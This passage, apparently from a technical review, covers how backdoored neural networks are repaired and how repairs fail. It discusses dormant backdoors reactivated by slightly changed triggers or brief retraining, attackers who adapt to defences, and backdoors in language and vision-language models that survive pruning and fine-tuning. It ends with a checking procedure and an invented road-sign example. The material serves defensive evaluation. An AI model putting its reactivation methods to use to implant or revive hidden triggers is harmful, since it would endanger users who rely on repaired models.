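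This could mean that removal separated the classes and the Neural Cleanse search missed most of the change, or that the retrained networks were harder for ABS to search, so it missed small triggers that still worked. Both searches give only upper bounds, so we can't tell which from the scores alone. A useful check would be to test the repaired network with the triggers each search found before the repair, and to start new searches from those triggers.

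In *DECK*, Tao and colleagues also measured distances with simple filters on two of the clean networks. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, Neural Cleanse and MOTH both scored about +10%, and pruning scored −7%. On a ResNet-32 for house numbers, MOTH scored −69% and distillation −35%, while pruning scored +11%. The average filter distance in the MOTH network fell from 23.30 to 11.20, so an attacker would need a filter about half as strong.

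The near-zero averages for removal can therefore be misleading. Removal changes distances, sometimes by a lot, but whether it increases or decreases them depends on the network and the kind of trigger. Gains in other networks don't help a user whose own network has lost distance.

Hardening may also have benefited from more data on the clean networks. Neural Cleanse used 10% of the original training set and distillation used 5%. Tao and colleagues state a 5% limit for MOTH only when it was removing planted backdoors, so it may have had more data when it enlarged the distances between classes. MOTH's gains are probably too large for extra data to explain fully, but a comparison with equal data would be more convincing.

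### Distances in poisoned networks

Both studies measured class distances only in networks without planted backdoors. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because removal is meant for poisoned networks, and the results show only how it affects the distances in clean ones.

The test on clean networks is particularly artificial for Neural Cleanse, because its removal step depends on first detecting a backdoor. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) lists the step as "not applicable" to networks without one for this reason. In the Purdue tests, Neural Cleanse changed the accuracy of every clean network, so it evidently retrained them all, and it may have been unlearning natural triggers.

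A fall in attack success is also weak evidence about the distance between classes. Suppose a planted patch of size 20 moves most stop signs into the speed-limit class. The distance from stop sign to speed limit is then at most 20. If removal stops the patch from working, 20 is no longer a known upper bound, but another patch of size 20, or even 15, might still work.

The usual average would also hide most of the effect. In a network with ten classes, a class-to-class backdoor shortens one of the 90 distances. If removal tripled that distance and left the others unchanged, the average relative change would be 200% / 90, or about 2.2%. For an all-to-one backdoor, tripling the nine affected distances would give an average of 20%. A successful removal could therefore score close to zero.

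The latent shifts that Iwahana and colleagues calculated give indirect evidence of where a poisoned network would be weakest without its backdoor. The attacker's target class needed the smallest shift in every poisoned network, so this evidence comes from the class with the second-smallest shift.

In the clean network for German traffic signs, classes 2 and 39 needed the smallest shifts. In five of the six poisoned networks, one of those two classes needed the second-smallest shift, behind the attacker's target. On Tiny ImageNet, class 160 needed the smallest shift in the clean network and came second in four of the six poisoned ones. The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10, where one of the two classes with the smallest shifts in the clean network came second in three of the six poisoned ones.

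This suggests that the pattern of weak classes comes mostly from the data and that poisoning adds a shortcut on top of it. If so, removing only the shortcut would leave class 160 as one of the easiest targets on Tiny ImageNet. The evidence comes from latent shifts, not trigger sizes, and from networks that hadn't been repaired. But the explanation fits the finding that clean networks trained on the same pictures share many natural backdoors.

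Later comparisons of removal methods mostly report only accuracy and attack success. *UNIT* (2024), for example, compares a new method with seven others on 14 attacks using only those two measures. Wei and colleagues measure a distance before and after repair, but it is between two sets of weights, not between classes. Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring class separation, but their estimate covers only the direction of the planted trigger.

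Computing time limits these comparisons more than the supply of poisoned networks does. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) tested 16 removal methods in 288 attack scenarios, in a total of 122,236 experiments. According to Tao and colleagues, however, comparing all the methods on a single TrojAI network usually takes days, so they measured only 100 random pairs of classes in each network. In a network with 45 classes, such a sample has about a 5% chance of including the one pair that a class-to-class backdoor affects.

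But researchers who plant a backdoor know which pair of classes to measure. Each distance usually takes three searches, so six would show how far apart the two classes were before and after removal. Measuring a few other pairs would show whether removal had also changed the distances between other classes.

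## How a repaired model can still fail, and how to check it

A low attack success rate shows that one trigger has stopped working, but it doesn't measure how close that trigger is to working again. Suppose a network scores "cat" 4 points above the target class on a typical cat picture, and the trigger raises the target's score by 9 points relative to cat, so the attack works. If a repair cuts the trigger's effect to 3.5 points, the attack fails on that picture, although more than a third of the effect remains. A slightly different trigger or a little more training could add the missing half point.

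### Dormant backdoors

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for such remnants inside repaired networks. They picked out the neurons with the largest trigger-activated changes and recorded how those neurons responded to triggered pictures in a poisoned network, its repaired version and a clean network. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is

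average over layers of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

where S_repaired is the similarity between the repaired and poisoned networks' responses, and S_clean is the similarity between the clean and poisoned ones. The poisoned network scores 1 and the clean one scores 0. If S_clean is 0.4 and S_repaired is 0.7 in some layer, that layer contributes 0.5.

The coefficient often stayed high after attack success had fallen almost to zero. It was notably high for feature shift tuning, perhaps because that method resets the final layer and leaves much of the backdoor in the earlier layers. It was lower for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU.

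The researchers then tested slightly changed triggers on CIFAR-10, with each pixel altered by at most 13 of 255 brightness levels. Across seven attacks and six repair methods, the original trigger worked 17% of the time after repair. The changed trigger worked 94% of the time for an attacker who could see the network's weights, and 60% for one who could only send the network pictures and read its scores.

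The same procedure also worked on clean networks with the same dataset and architecture, 85% of the time with access to the weights and 57% without. Most of the apparent reactivation on CIFAR-10 could therefore be an ordinary weakness unrelated to the old backdoor. The evidence for dormant backdoors is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the procedure, with access to the weights, worked 71% of the time on repaired networks and 40% on clean ones.

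### Relearning after a repair

Brief retraining gives clearer evidence. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs on 1,000 pictures, one to ten of which carried the trigger. They did the same to a clean network and to one repaired with the real trigger and true labels, a repair that a defender could rarely make. The table averages their results over four attacks on a ResNet-18. BTI-DBF is a trigger-inversion method, and path-aware minimization is the remedy they propose.

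| Network | Attack success before retraining (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial pruning | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| Path-aware minimization | 2.2 | 4.6 |

Networks repaired with feature shift tuning, the group's own earlier method, relapsed like the others. An outside attacker usually can't retrain a deployed network, but its owner might retrain it on new data that contains a few poisoned pictures. The researchers also found a way to reactivate backdoors without retraining the deployed network. This method raised attack success on repaired networks by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean ones.

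They explain the relapses by mixing the weights of the poisoned and repaired networks. For the ordinary repairs, attack success rose above 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the poisoned network. For the repair with the real trigger, it stayed low until the poisoned share exceeded 80%. Path-aware minimization tries to move the weights equally far away by updating them as

W ← W − η · ∇L(W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖)

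Here W₀ are the poisoned weights, W are the current weights, and η is the training step size. The program takes a step of length ρ from the current weights back towards the poisoned ones, computes the update that would reduce the loss L at that point, and applies it to the current weights. L is calculated on clean pictures and pictures stamped with recovered triggers, all with their true labels.

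The remedy did less well in a broader test. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) retrained networks that had been repaired after ten different attacks, including several whose triggers share many features with ordinary pictures. Retraining raised average attack success from 12.86% to 45.18% in networks repaired with path-aware minimization, and from 10.83% to 77.73% in those repaired with SAU. They attribute the first result to the recovered triggers, which were often poor copies of the real ones.

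BI-BAU searches for changes to a picture that make the poisoned network assign it to the target class but leave its content intact. It then retrains the network on the changed pictures with their true labels. One penalty protects the weights that matter for clean pictures, and another pushes the weights that matter for the backdoor away from their old values. Attack success rose only from 3.91% to 12.48% when the repaired network was retrained further, but the repair had lowered accuracy from 90.32% to 84.18%.

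Even repairing a network with the real trigger did not always prevent a relapse. On an attack that imitates reflections in glass, retraining raised the attack success rate of a network repaired this way from 2.60% to 70.80%. Some triggers may be easy to learn from a few examples, so a relapse is evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the same retraining fails to implant the backdoor in a clean network. The internal measure, a rescaled backdoor existence coefficient, is not conclusive either. On BadNets, SAU and BI-BAU had similar scores, 0.173 and 0.150, yet retraining brought attack success to 96.90% in one case and 3.60% in the other.

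Other groups have started running these tests on their own methods. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that its pruning method is about as vulnerable to reactivation as FT-SAM and slightly more vulnerable than SAU. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested models that process both pictures and text. Models repaired with two pruning methods relapsed strongly after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples. Those repaired with the paper's own method, which removes suspect directions from the weights, relapsed much more slowly.

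### Attackers who know the defence

Tao and colleagues tested DECK against an attacker who prepares for it while poisoning the network. With 20% of the data poisoned, the attack worked 60.43% of the time before the defence and 9.94% after it. The poisoning had already lowered accuracy to 83.64%, compared with 91.52% for a clean network, so a buyer might have rejected the model anyway. With 50% poisoned, attack success fell from 74.94% to 4.42%, but accuracy before the repair was only 67.86%.

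The test covers one ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the defence's designers also chose the attack. It shows that one plausible attack strategy fails. An attacker with more time and a reason to succeed might find a better one, so a test that designers run on their own defence is most informative when the defence fails.

An informed attacker can also make the repair reduce accuracy more. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues trained backdoors to resemble the target class's ordinary features, BI-BAU kept attack success below 10% on average, even after retraining, but accuracy fell by almost 18 points. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) studied language models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. Removing the ten most influential attention heads left a backdoor working 63% of the time and lowered accuracy to 70%. Fine-tuning on clean data for 25 epochs at standard learning rates left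 the backdoor working at least 99% of the time.

### A checking procedure

The checks below need clean images that were not used in the repair, and these should resemble what the network will see in use. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* that repairs work much less well when the defender's clean data comes from a different source. The defender should also keep a copy of the unrepaired network and, if possible, obtain a clean network of the same design as a control. The quick checks come first, to catch bad repairs before anyone spends days searching for triggers.

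1. Measure accuracy for each class before and after the repair. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, found that adversarial pruning on CIFAR-100 lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points but accuracy on one class by 52. D3 raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points on another network while one class lost 25. Checking only the target class is not enough, since it was never the worst-hit class in 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair. They recommend reporting the largest loss and the average loss over the worst fifth of classes. With only 100 test pictures per class, as in CIFAR-100, small losses in the worst class may be chance.

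2. Measure attack success on the known or recovered trigger, then vary its position, size, colour and strength. The variations show whether the repair covers more than one exact pattern. Record how many triggered pictures get their true label, because a repair can send them to a different wrong class. Success on a trigger the defender invented says little about the attacker's. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of document-search models, researchers planted a trigger of their own and removed it completely, while the original backdoor survived.

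3. Measure class distance with both patches and pervasive triggers, and report the closest pair as well as the mean, which can hide it. A repair may help against one kind of trigger and hurt against the other. If testing every pair would take too long, start with the pairs whose confusion would do the most harm.

4. Scan the network again, preferably with a different search from the one used in the repair. The repair may have trained the network against exactly the triggers that the first search finds. The scan should look for both all-to-one and class-to-class triggers, and try the triggers found before the repair as starting points.

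5. Retrain a copy briefly with a few triggered pictures, and do the same to the clean control. If only the repaired network relapses, part of the backdoor probably remains. The number of triggered pictures has to be small. Min and colleagues used five for BadNets on CIFAR-10, because ten would have taught the backdoor to a clean network too. A defender without a clean network could compare the old trigger with a new patch of the same size. This step comes late because it needs a trigger close to the real one, which the earlier searches may supply.

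6. Compress or quantise the network as planned for release, and repeat the checks on that version. Some backdoors activate only after compression, and the compressed network is the one people will use.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a company has bought a network that reads ten kinds of road sign in 64-by-64-pixel pictures. An attacker has trained it to read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a 4-by-4 patch. Before testing the repair, the company decides to reject any network in which a patch of size 108 or less causes a dangerous mistake. A 6-by-6 patch has size 108, because each of its 36 pixels is counted once for each of three colours. The company also requires a feature distance of at least 12 between every pair of classes. All the numbers in the table are invented.

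| Check | Before repair | After repair | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (%) | 96.1 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Largest loss in any class (points) | – | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Attack success, known trigger (%) | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack success, best variation (%) | 98 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean pixel distance | 236 | 238 | 240 |
| Smallest pixel distance | 21 | 27 | 126 |
| Mean feature distance | 22 | 22 | 22 |
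| Smallest feature distance | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Pair flagged by a new scan | Stop to speed limit | Give way to priority road | None |
| Attack success after brief retraining (%) | – | 5 | 5 |
| Smallest pixel distance, 8-bit version | – | 26 | 121 |

The repaired network would pass if judged only on accuracy and attack success. The known trigger works 1% of the time, and its variations work only slightly more often. The retraining test also suggests that the old backdoor is gone, since the clean control reaches 4% after the same training.

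A patch of size 27, equivalent to nine pixels, still turns give-way signs into priority-road signs. The planted patch covered 16 pixels, so an attacker who finds the new one needs a smaller sticker. A car that makes this mistake might not yield. The company should not release the network yet, whether the weakness is natural or planted.

The company also uses the two distance measures to choose its next step. The feature distances meet its limit but the pixel distance doesn't, so the company hardens the network against patches with MOTH, training on this pair of classes in both directions. It then repeats every check, because hardening changes the weights and could lower accuracy or the feature distances. The smallest pixel distance rises to 126, and to 121 in the 8-bit version, so the network now meets both limits and the company can release it.

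The pass at 126 is less certain than the failure at 27, because a search can miss smaller patches. The company should therefore keep monitoring the network while it is in use, as Reese and colleagues recommend for any deployed model. If hardening had stalled below the limit, the company would have needed to stop repairing the network and either replace it or add a safeguard outside it, such as checking each priority-road sign against a map.
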